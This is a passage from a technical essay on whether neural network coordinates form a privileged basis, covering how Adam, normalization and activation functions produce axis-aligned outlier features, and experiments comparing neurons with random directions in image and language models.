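| Attention's final output, each coordinate | 6.02 | residual stream |

The gate in the last row multiplies the vector that attention adds to the residual stream, so it privileges the stream's axes. Unequal gains on a block's output have the same effect.

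The results are little evidence that language models benefit from gating value coordinates separately. On head outputs, separate gates gave a perplexity only 0.03 lower than one gate per head, while adding 201 million parameters instead of 1.6 million. On the values themselves, separate gates did slightly worse than one gate per head. If the gates within a trained head mostly rise and fall together, its value coordinates could be mixed with little error, despite the privileged basis.

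## Other per-coordinate operations, in the network and in training

Gates and activation functions privilege a basis because they act on each coordinate separately every time the network runs. Many other per-coordinate operations act only during training or affect only how the computer stores the numbers. These may explain why the finished network's activations line up with the axes, even though they don't prevent anyone from rotating it.

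| Operation | What it affects | Changes of basis it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | function | reorder; multiply by positive numbers |
| Vocabulary coordinates | function | none |
| Added bias | function | any invertible matrix |
| Batch normalization | training (a fixed linear step afterwards) | reorder and rescale during training |
| Dropout | training | reorder and rescale |
| L2 penalty | training | rotations |
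| L1 penalty | training | reorder; flip signs |
| Gradient descent | training | rotations |
| Adam | training | reorder; flip signs |
| Low-precision formats | stored numbers | reorder; flip signs |

### Pooling, normalization, biases and the vocabulary

*Max pooling* shrinks an image by keeping each channel's largest value among neighbouring positions. If two positions have the channel vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), pooling gives (1, 1), and if both have (1, 0), it gives (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation of the channels, the first pair becomes (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which pools to (0.71, 0.71). The second pair now pools to the same vector, so no later matrix can recover the difference between the two cases. Max pooling therefore privileges the channels. Average pooling is linear, so it works equally well in any basis.

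*Batch normalization* subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of training examples and divides by its standard deviation. Two uncorrelated channels with variances 4 and 1 both end up with variance 1. Rotating the data by 45 degrees first gives both channels variance 2.5, so the division shrinks them equally and the data stay stretched. After training, the means and divisors are fixed, so the neighbouring matrices can absorb them.

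An added bias also has one number per coordinate, but it doesn't privilege a basis. For a bias b,

R(h + b) = Rh + Rb,

so one can rotate the bias along with the vector. The result Rb is just another list of numbers, which the architecture allows. A list of unequal gains, by contrast, generally doesn't remain a list of gains after a rotation.

The vocabulary coordinates are the most strictly fixed, because each belongs to one token. In a hidden layer, the next matrix can undo a swap of two coordinates, but swapping the scores for "cat" and "dog" changes what the model predicts. Fixed vocabulary coordinates don't privilege the residual stream's axes, because a token's score is the dot product of the normalized stream vector with that token's output vector, and rotating both vectors together leaves the score unchanged.

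### Penalties, dropout and rounding

An L2 penalty, as in weight decay, is the same for every rotated version of a network but not for stretched versions. If a linear hidden unit has incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, multiplying a by c and dividing b by c preserves the function but changes the penalty to c²a² + b²/c². The penalty is smallest when the two rescaled weights have equal magnitude.

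An L1 penalty adds up the weights' absolute values instead of their squares. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71), raises the penalty from 1 to about 1.41, so it favours weights aligned with the axes. Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that among norms built from powers of a matrix's entries, only the one that uses squares is unaffected by rotation.

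Dropout also singles out the axes, but it can push features away from them. Suppose it sets each coordinate to zero with probability one half and doubles the rest. A feature of strength 1 on a single axis is then read as 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. If two coordinates share the feature equally, it is read as 0, 1 or 2, with a variance of 0.5. Dropout therefore favors spreading a feature across several coordinates when the layer has spare ones.

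He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, obtained a result that fits this. When they removed dropout from the training of a 125-million-parameter transformer, the stream's kurtosis rose from 25.6 to 46.7, and it also rose in two modified architectures. (They calculate kurtosis from each coordinate's typical size over many inputs, so their values aren't comparable with those for single tokens.)

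Low-precision arithmetic may also favor features that align with the axes. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only every second whole number between 256 and 512, so 256 + 0.5 rounds to 256. A small feature can therefore be lost to rounding if it shares a coordinate with a large one, but not if each has its own coordinate. Quantization is coarser still, and its error also depends on the axes, so rotating the residual stream can reduce it. But rounding only perturbs the function that the exact weights define, and that function is the same in every rotated version of the network.

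### One step of gradient descent and one step of Adam

Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Ignoring a tiny constant in the denominator, this ratio is 1 or −1 at the first step for every parameter with a nonzero gradient, after a standard correction to the averages. The first step therefore moves all these parameters by the same amount.

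Take two parameters with gradient (3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, and repeat the step after a 45-degree rotation:

| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the original coordinates | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Gradient in the rotated coordinates | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Step in the rotated coordinates | (−0.14, −0.28) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| That step, rotated back | (−0.3, −0.1) | (−0.14, 0) |

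Gradient descent takes the same step in both coordinate systems. Adam changes both parameters when it runs in the original coordinates, but only the first when it runs in the rotated ones.

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give the general proof that gradient descent is *rotationally equivariant*. Rotating the parameters rotates the gradient, so every step rotates too, and so does the whole training run. Momentum, which adds up past gradients, preserves this property. Adam lacks it because it squares each entry of the gradient, and rotating a vector before squaring its entries gives a different result from rotating it afterward.

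Because gradient descent is equivariant under rotations of the residual stream, it is not biased toward the stored axes. If the architecture permits rotations and the starting weights are Gaussian, every rotated copy of a trained network is an equally likely outcome. This argument fails for Adam, but that doesn't imply that Adam will move features onto the axes.

Singh showed that what Adam learns in attention depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Two transformers started out computing the same function, but their queries and keys differed by a rotation within each head. Under gradient descent, the models stayed equivalent up to numerical noise. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as two models whose starting weights differed by a random perturbation of about 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%.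 These products don't depend on the coordinates inside a head, so the two models had learned different attention patterns. The experiment didn't measure alignment with the axes.

How fast a network trains with Adam also depends on the basis in which its parameters are stored. When Maes and colleagues randomly rotated the whole parameter space, a GPT-2 model trained 16% more slowly and a small vision transformer 96% more slowly. Rotating only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no harm, and a rotation computed from the gradients made GPT-2 train faster than in the original basis.

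### Anthropic's search for the cause

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tried to explain Tim Dettmers's observation that certain stream coordinates in large transformers had values up to 20 times larger than any others. They reproduced it in a 200-million-parameter model with a stream of width 1,280. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates, and the outliers grew from earlier to later layers. The kurtosis of the activation vectors was also far above 3.

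LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations, since it subtracts the mean and has a gain for each coordinate. The researchers replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, so it treats all directions alike. The new model performed as well as the old one, but its activations had tails at least as heavy.

The next possible explanation was rounding. Rotating the trained model changed the loss far less than using a different random seed does, so once trained, the model evidently didn't need its features on particular coordinates for numerical precision.

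Rounding could still have influenced training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. In one model, all layers shared a single rotation, so the stream used one basis and all the layers computed in another. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. The neighbouring weights could absorb the rotations, so both models could still learn the same functions as without them.

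| Model | Performance | Tails in the stream's own coordinates | Tails in the coordinates the MLP reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rotation | same as the baseline | none, kurtosis about 3 | about as heavy as in the baseline |
| Independent rotations | same as the baseline | none, kurtosis about 3 | slight, mainly in early layers |

The outliers appeared in the basis where the layers computed. If rounding in the running sum had caused them, they should have appeared in the residual stream's own coordinates. Adam also rescales the weights in the layers' basis, so it was the most likely remaining cause. The tails were slight when the rotations were independent, which suggests that one layer has only a small effect and that large outliers develop when many layers share the same axes.

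The researchers only tentatively identified Adam as the cause, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination and might have missed another mechanism. They left some follow-up experiments undone and didn't report the most direct test, training the same model with a different optimizer.

### Changing the optimizer

A later experiment made this comparison in a language model with 12 million parameters, trained on synthetic children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, it stayed near 3. SGD reached the same loss, although it needed about 16 times as many steps, so the difference wasn't simply due to a worse model. This is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model, though it doesn't show that Adam is the only possible cause.

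Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients by fixed random matrices, applies Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam isn't rotationally equivariant, but its special directions are unrelated to the stored axes. All the models in the table used a modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing.

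| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one for the whole vector | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, a relative of Adam | one for the whole vector | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | one for the whole vector | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one for the whole vector | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one for the whole vector | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

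The SGD models were trained eight times as long as the others, so OrthoAdam is the more informative comparison with Adam. It removed the heavy tails with the same length of training and nearly the same perplexity.

The last row shows that Adam isn't the only source. During training, each gain on a block's input is a parameter tied to one coordinate, so the gains can favour the axes even when the optimizer doesn't. They don't restrict rotations of the finished network, because the next matrix can absorb the gains. Biases matter much less, since removing them from an Adam-trained model lowered the kurtosis only from 292 to 264.

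It is hard to explain why the choice of softmax affected kurtosis so much in Kaul and colleagues' experiments. With ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam and a single gain, the kurtosis was 323. In a 130-million-parameter model based on Llama 2, OrthoAdam left the kurtosis at about 170 with ordinary softmax, the same as Adam did, but reduced it to 6.9 with the modified softmax (both values exclude the first token of each text). Softmax acts on token positions and doesn't single out any stream coordinate, so it shouldn't by itself align anything with the axes. Elhage and colleagues' caution about an unidentified mechanism still seems justified.

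He et al. found that the optimizer and the normalization act together to raise kurtosis. In their 125-million-parameter transformer, replacing Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam's rule in coordinates calculated from the gradients, reduced the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and also improved perplexity. Keeping Adam but removing the normalization layers, with other changes to stabilize training, also worked. At 7 billion parameters, the kurtosis then peaked below 10, while a standard model's exceeded 600. Removing only the gains didn't help, so the effect came from dividing by the vector's size.

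That division treats all directions alike, so it can explain why a large component develops but not why it lies on an axis. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) suggests that such a component is useful because it raises the size of the whole vector, so normalization shrinks all the other components. A large component in any direction would have this effect. When the researchers gave a model learned gains before the normalization, which could serve the same purpose, its largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988. Normalization may therefore cause a large component to develop, while Adam or the gains determine its direction, though nobody has shown that the two causes are this separate.

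An identity from He and colleagues helps separate these effects. For n inputs and d coordinates, with activations scaled so that their average square is 1,

n²d · kurtosis + overlap between coordinates = similarity between inputs.

Here the similarity is the sum of squared dot products between all pairs of inputs, including each input with itself. The overlap is the corresponding sum for pairs of different coordinates. Rotating the stream leaves the right-hand side unchanged but moves some of the total between kurtosis and overlap. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam pushes the total towards kurtosis and SOAP pushes it towards overlap. Its bound covers the main second-order effect of one small step, so it doesn't establish what happens over a whole training run.

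Researchers have also tested Muon, an optimizer that is fully equivariant. Muon takes the singular value decomposition of the accumulated gradient matrix, UΣVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as the step. Multiplying the gradient by a rotation Q replaces Vᵀ with VᵀQ, so the step becomes UVᵀQ, the original step rotated. Earlier, *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (Ling, Sharp and Jacobson, 2022) made Adam rotation-equivariant for geometry problems by accounting for which parameters form a vector.

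In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Muon to train 1.4-billion-parameter language models on 100 billion tokens. They report excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3).

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon for everything | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, a single normalization gain and extra embedding matrices | 0.04 |

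The extra matrices mix the coordinates after the embeddings and before the final scores, so outliers in the embeddings don't stay on one axis. The last model matched the Adam model's average benchmark score, and the outliers did not return in a trillion-token training run with this method. Like Kaul and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that strong alignment with the stream's axes can be avoided, and that replacing Adam in most of the network isn't enough.

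The finding matters for current models because several developers have adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds Kimi K2. Developers usually still train embeddings and biases with Adam, so the stream of a model trained with Muon may still have statistical alignment.

### Directions defined by the prediction

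*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) proposes a kind of privilege that comes from content instead of coordinates. When a model predicts "Paris", the output vector for "Paris" defines a direction in the residual stream, which Guda calls the prediction direction. Guda claims this direction is a "privileged anchor" around which the rest of the stream is organized, based on evidence from 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

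Guda removed each activation vector's component along the prediction direction, then found the directions in which the remainders varied most between prompts. To test their effect, Guda rotated the activations within a small group of these directions at every generation step, about 70% of the way through the network. Guda reports that rotating within the leading group changed the output after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 5.6 for the next group and 22.9 for a random 12-dimensional subspace.

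These results show that the directions with the most variation affect the next few words, but they are weak evidence that the prediction direction organizes them. In a stream of width 4,096, a random direction is typically within about a degree of perpendicular to any given direction, so the angles of 84 to 87 degrees between the prediction direction and the main directions of variation are less striking than Guda suggests. Because the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the main directions, removing it changes them very little, and the leading group should be close to what an ordinary principal component analysis would find. Rotating within a random subspace also disturbs the vector less, because that subspace contains much less of the activity.

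Guda reports a difference from ordinary principal components. On a measure of how tightly folded the data are, the ordinary components reproduced about 80% of the trend across groups for the simplest prompts, but only 46% for the most varied. Guda acknowledges that this comparison lacks a proper control and suggests repeating it with the directions of other tokens. Without that test, the difference could come from removing any token's direction, not just the predicted token's.

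Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't give the stream a privileged basis. The output vectors rotate with the stream, and the prediction direction changes with the predicted token. The architecture fixes the vocabulary coordinates, and the learned weights connect them to directions in the stream, which may be a reason to study those directions.

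## Neurons against random directions in image networks

Although an activation function can make a layer's axes special, and training can draw activations towards them, a single neuron may still be no easier to understand than a random direction in the same layer. Researchers first compared the two in image networks, where they could look at the pictures that activate a neuron.

### Inspecting the top images

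In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that interpreting a unit from the images that activate it most means choosing a direction in the layer's activation space. If φ(x) is the activation vector for the image x, the activation of unit i is the dot product φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ is the unit vector along axis i. One can equally replace eᵢ with a random vector v and collect the images with the largest φ(x)·v.

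The researchers compared individual units with random directions in several image networks, including one that classified handwritten digits. In the digit network, the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The random directions looked as meaningful as the units, and the researchers concluded that there was no distinction between them.

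We can't tell from the top images whether individual neurons are special, because those images show only the extreme end of a direction's range. Suppose two neurons each detect one feature, with activations up to 1, and no image contains both features. The direction (0.8, 0.6) then responds to feature 1 with values up to 0.8 and to feature 2 with values up to 0.6. Every image that scores above 0.6 contains feature 1, so the top images look as consistent as the first neuron's, even though the direction responds to both features. People are also good at finding a common theme in a few pictures, especially simple ones like digits.

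### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, in most cases pixel by pixel. They then tested each unit as a detector of each of 1,197 concepts:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
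2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Divide the area that the marked region shares with the concept by the total area that either of them covers. This ratio, summed over the dataset, is called *intersection over union* (IoU).
4. Give the unit the label of its best concept, and count it as a detector if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

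The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept and a unit's marked region each cover 0.5% of the total area, the IoU passes 0.04 once about 8% of the marked region lies on the concept, so a "detector" may respond mostly to other things. Still, two unrelated regions of this size would have an IoU of about 0.0025, one-sixteenth of the threshold. Bau and colleagues also report that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

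"Network Dissection" compared neurons with random directions in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, trained here to recognize scenes. When a random rotation Q replaced the layer's 256 units with random directions, the number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. If concepts lay along most directions, the random directions would have detected about as many concepts as the units did.

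They also rotated the layer gradually. A random rotation Q of the 256-dimensional space turns 128 perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. The matrix Q^α turns each plane by a fraction α of that angle, so increasing α from 0 to 1 moves the axes smoothly from the stored ones to random ones. The number of detectors decreased as α increased.

Rotating the layer's activations after the ReLU preserves their information, because the next layer can undo the rotation by multiplying by Qᵀ. *Network Dissection* relies on that algebra, and a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), confirmed the point by training. With the lower layers of a scene-recognition AlexNet frozen, retraining the upper layers raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with rotated activations and to 51.9% without the rotation. The researchers also repeated the full rotation ten times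 on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on the object dataset ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

The same study helps explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw. For most concepts, the best single unit matched the concept better than the best rotated direction did, both by eye and by IoU. For some concepts, such as heads, the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent, but its overlap with the concept across the whole dataset was lower. Its top images made the direction look purer than it was, as in the example of (0.8, 0.6).

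### Removing the ReLU

An 80% loss suggests that training aligned concepts with the axes, but it doesn't explain why. Godfrey and colleagues expected the activation function to be the cause, because their symmetry theorem ties the axes of a ReLU layer to the ReLU. If they were right, single units should have no advantage over random directions in a layer without an activation function.

The experiments used three networks trained on ImageNet. The first, ResNet-50, adds each block's output to a running sum and applies a ReLU to the result. The second is a modified ResNet-50 that omits the ReLU on the sum but keeps those inside the blocks. Apart from the per-channel scaling that batch normalization does during training, everything that acts on its running sum is linear, so one can rotate the sum much like a transformer's residual stream. The third, a ConvNeXt, is a newer convolutional design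 that also has no activation function on the sum.

| Network | ReLU on the running sum | Detectors in the stored axes | Effect of rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | many | fewer detectors |
| Modified ResNet-50 | no | far fewer | about the same number |
| ConvNeXt | no | far fewer | more detectors |

The modified network still classified 76.1% of test images correctly, so the missing ReLU had not badly damaged its performance. The result also fits Bird's later experiments on small autoencoders, where moving the activation function's special directions moved the activations with them. Both removing the special directions and moving them had the effect one would expect if the activation function causes the alignment.

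The last two networks have few detectors to lose, so their flat curves are weaker evidence than they would be if the counts had started high. But a low, flat curve would also be expected if the concepts lie in directions unrelated to the axes. The stored axes would then be random directions with respect to the concepts, and should yield about as few detectors as the axes of an ordinary ResNet-50 after a full rotation.

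But the curve would look the same if the modified network did not represent these concepts along single directions. Training a linear readout for each concept in both networks could distinguish the two explanations. If the readouts worked equally well, the concepts would be present in both networks, and only their relation to the axes would differ. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that random directions are as meaningful as the units of an ordinary network, because units and random directions were about equally poor without the ReLU.

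The extra detectors in the ordinary ResNet-50 probably come from the learned weights rather than from the ReLU's clipping. A ReLU doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so as long as a unit is on at more than 0.5% of positions, its top 0.5% are the same before and after the ReLU, although enlarging the activation map can shift the edges of the marked region slightly. The selectivity must therefore already be present in the sum that enters the ReLU.

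The measurement may also understate the modified network's detectors because Network Dissection examines only a channel's highest values, and a channel without a ReLU can carry one concept in its high positive values and another in its strongly negative ones. The comparison is not perfectly controlled either. Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves but used existing weights for the other two, and ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in many ways besides the missing activation function.

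The symmetry argument does not predict the increase in ConvNeXt, since a rotation should make no difference if the axes are arbitrary. An outlier channel might explain it. Godfrey and colleagues' main comparison used the share of units that detect something, not the number of different concepts detected. If one channel varied more than all the others combined, many rotated directions would largely follow it. If that channel detected a concept, those directions would all count as detectors of the same concept, which would raise the share without increasing the number of different concepts.

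Results from inside the blocks of the two ResNets fit the theory less well. The share of interpretable units there also tended to rise with rotation, even in the ordinary ResNet-50. Every convolutional layer in that network leads to a ReLU, so by the symmetry test its channels have an architecturally privileged basis, yet random directions did at least as well as single units. The contrast at the running sum is good evidence that an activation function can make single units more interpretable than random directions, but it evidently doesn't do so in every layer that has one.

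### What the labels can and cannot measure

All these counts depend on which concepts Broden labels, so a unit that detects something else is not counted, however selective it is. To check the labels assigned to units, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated a unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of them.

| AlexNet layer | Raters accepted the automatic label | Raters accepted a human description |
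|---|---|---|
| First | 37% | 82% |
| Third | 54% | 83% |
| Fifth | 71% | 91% |

The table covers only units that people could describe. The labels work best in the fifth layer, where the rotation tests took place, and miss much of what units do in the first layer.

A limited vocabulary doesn't by itself explain the loss under rotation. Bau and colleagues used the same labels before and after, so missing words would lower both counts. The loss would be misleading only if the rotated directions tended to detect equally coherent properties that people have no word for. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but the axes would still be the better place to look for concepts that people can name.

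The measure shares a weakness with top images. Although it is computed over the whole dataset, it uses only the positions where a unit's activation is in the top 0.5%, so the unit's behavior at the other 99.5% doesn't affect its score. Elhage and colleagues lost confidence in their ratings of language-model neurons for a similar reason.

The number of detectors also depends on more than the activation function. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, adding batch normalization to AlexNet significantly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. The paper suggests that normalization lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. This is only an intuition, and it is not obviously right, because batch normalization rescales each channel separately and a ReLU still follows. Networks with batch normalization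 can still have many detectors. ResNets use it throughout, and they had the most detectors of the five architectures in the same study.

### Do separately trained networks use the same axes?

One test that requires no labels is to train two networks separately and compare their units. If the axes are arbitrary, units in one network should resemble units in the other no more than random directions do.

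Most measures of similarity between networks ignore rotations by design, so they can't detect a privileged basis. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a measure that is sensitive to rotations. For two layers of equal size, it finds the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest average correlation over a set of images. For layers of different sizes, it can split a unit's match among several partners, but all units in the same layer must have equal total weight.

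The condition matters because without it a wide layer can look similar to everything. Let network X have three units, let Y have three units uncorrelated with those of X, and let Z contain all six. If we pair each unit in X or Y with its best match in Z, both networks match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5 with Z, because each has counterparts for only half of Z's units.

Khosla and Williams compared image classifiers that differed in random starting weights, architecture (ResNet20 or VGG16) or training data (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100). In each comparison they gradually rotated one network's activations, as Bau and colleagues had done. The two networks matched best in the original axes, and the match declined as the rotation grew. Networks with different starting weights showed this in both early and late layers. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*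 (2026) reports a small but consistent effect of the same kind between language models.

Khosla and Williams also used soft matching to compare networks with brain scans of four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Convolutional networks and vision transformers ranked similarly under linear regression on their activations, but convolutional networks ranked higher under soft matching in the ventral stream, the brain's main pathway for recognizing objects. The vectors compared came from the end of each network. In a vision transformer, these come from the residual stream, with no activation function directly before them, so a weaker match between individual coordinates is unsurprising. However, the architectures also differ in other ways, and each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons.

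Later research has mainly compared brains with networks. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ask whether the tuning of single neurons matters or is arbitrary in both. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that high-level perceptual areas favour particular axes consistently across people. They mention as a plausible reason that faces, places and food are biologically important. That reason would not apply directly to a network trained only to classify images, so if such networks also have consistent axes, something else must produce them.

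### Many workable bases

Brown and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in the same year. They first tested whether the axes matter. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated the first layer's output before its ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the rest. Then they did the same to each later layer in turn. The later layers couldn't undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. In the retrained AlexNet, where the rotation came after the ReLU, it had barely affected performance.

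They then compared networks trained from different random starting weights, using the best one-to-one pairing of neurons. In ResNet20s of up to 32 times the usual width, the correlation between paired neurons stayed nearly constant and far below 1. There is a theoretical reason to expect it to rise with width, because two infinitely wide networks would start out with the same collection of neurons in a different order. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones.

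Averaging the weights of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy is only weak evidence that they learned the same neurons. Earlier work reordered one network's neurons to match another's before averaging, and found that the averaged network loses less accuracy the wider it is, which seemed to show that wide networks learn the same neurons. But Brown and colleagues found that the loss also shrinks with width without reordering, and when a trained network is averaged with a random one, evidently because wide networks tolerate noise in their weights.

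The two studies are compatible because they compare the match with different things.

| Study | The match between trained networks, compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla and Williams | the same networks after a rotation | better |
| Brown and colleagues | a perfect match | much worse |
| Brown and colleagues | the match between untrained networks | worse at most widths |

Suppose one network has a neuron for each of three uncorrelated features, and another has a neuron for the first feature but represents the other two along directions at 45 degrees to its neuron axes. The best pairing of their neurons gives correlations of 1, 0.71 and 0.71, an average of about 0.8. A random rotation of a wide layer would mix hundreds of features into every unit and reduce the average much further. Real networks also seem to match partially, though less well than in this example. *Contravariance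 Theory* (2026) calls two networks *weakly aligned* if a linear map plus a constant converts one's activations into the other's, and *strongly aligned* if each axis of one corresponds to an axis of the other, up to scale. In the stitching experiments, separately trained image networks came close to weak alignment but were only partially strongly aligned.

The comparison with untrained networks also affects how to read Khosla and Williams's result. Two random ReLU layers already have some neurons in common, especially when wide, so part of the advantage of the stored axes over rotated ones may come from the ReLU rather than from learning the same features. Rotating untrained networks in the same way would show how large that part is.

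Brown and colleagues made the axes of two networks agree more closely by copying the first few blocks of one trained network into the other, freezing them, and training the remaining blocks from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to raise the correlation between neurons substantially, both in ConvNeXts trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Much of the disagreement between separately trained networks therefore seems to begin in the early layers. Many bases work, and later layers seem to adapt to the one they receive.

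## Neurons against random directions in language models

Text has no equivalent of Broden's pixel labels, so researchers who compare a language model's neurons with other directions need different measures. One is how well a short written description predicts a unit's activations. Another is how few units account for a particular behavior of the model. The two measures can give different results because how easily a unit can be described doesn't determine how much it affects the output.

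### Scoring a written description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the first measure at OpenAI. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize the procedure, which uses language models in three roles:

1. The subject is the model under study, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers run it on 50,000 passages and keep the 20 that activate a neuron most.
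2. The explainer, GPT-4, reads these passages with the neuron's activations and writes a short description.
3. The simulator, also GPT-4, receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of the test passages.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Many neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain almost no passages that activate them. The researchers also report a "top-and-random" score, which mixes strongly activating passages with random ones. Another version, which takes more compute, puts the predicted activations into the model and measures how much its output changes, but the correlation proved a reasonable substitute.

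Suppose that each of the 6,400 neurons in one of GPT-2 XL's MLP layers followed a single describable feature perfectly, and that the features were independent and equally variable. Every neuron would then score 1. A random direction mixes the neurons with weights of about 1/80 each, and its largest weight is around 0.05. Its correlation with a feature equals its weight on that feature's neuron, so describing the direction by any single feature would score at most about 0.05. If the features instead lay along directions unrelated to the neuron axes, the neurons would score as poorly as random directions. The gap between neurons and random directions in the same layer therefore indicates how well features align with neurons, whereas the neurons' score alone also depends on how good the explainer and simulator are.

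### The comparisons of 2023

Real neurons scored far below 1 on average, with a mean top-and-random score of 0.147 in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI found that over 1,000 of the model's about 307,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. Scores fell in later layers and dropped steeply in larger subject models.

Bills and colleagues then looked for better directions in layer 10. They started from a random direction, then repeatedly had GPT-4 describe it and adjusted it to match the simulator's predictions more closely. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons. The layer evidently contains directions that are much easier to describe than a typical neuron. But these directions were no longer random, because the search selected them for high scores, so the result doesn't show that neurons are as arbitrary as random directions. It also doesn't show that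 the model uses these directions. In a space of 6,400 dimensions, one can usually find a direction that tracks some simple property of the text, such as whether the current token is a comma, even if no later layer uses it.

For the main comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia-70m to reconstruct each activation vector from a few learned directions. They scored 150 of the learned directions per layer with OpenAI's procedure. In the early layers, these scored far higher than the stored axes, random directions, principal components, or directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent signals. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the autoencoder did about as well as ICA, and in the final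 layer it offered almost no improvement.

These results provide little evidence about neurons because they concern the residual stream rather than an MLP's hidden layer. Arora and colleagues still cite this paper as an example of the general belief that neurons are a poor basis for interpretation.

The LessWrong post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied the same procedure to MLP activations as well. It scored between 40 and 150 directions per method and found that sparse coding, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, beat neurons, principal components and ICA. Neurons could score below learned directions and still score far above random ones, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the axes matter either.

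A master's thesis from the same year, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023), comes closer to testing the axes. Kearney measured how well a single direction in GPT-2 medium could detect each of twelve linguistic concepts, such as whether a word is a plural noun. For each concept, Kearney sampled 5,000 tokens that had the property and 5,000 that lacked it, projected their activation vectors onto every direction in a set, and recorded the best accuracy any one direction achieved, where guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for two concepts, measured in the residual stream after the attention step of layer 5.

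| Set of directions | Token repeats an earlier one | Third-to-last token in its sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' input weights | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Neurons' output weights | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Singular vectors of the input weights | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Singular vectors of the output weights | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Stored axes of the stream | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Singular vectors of the activations | 0.62 | 0.61 |

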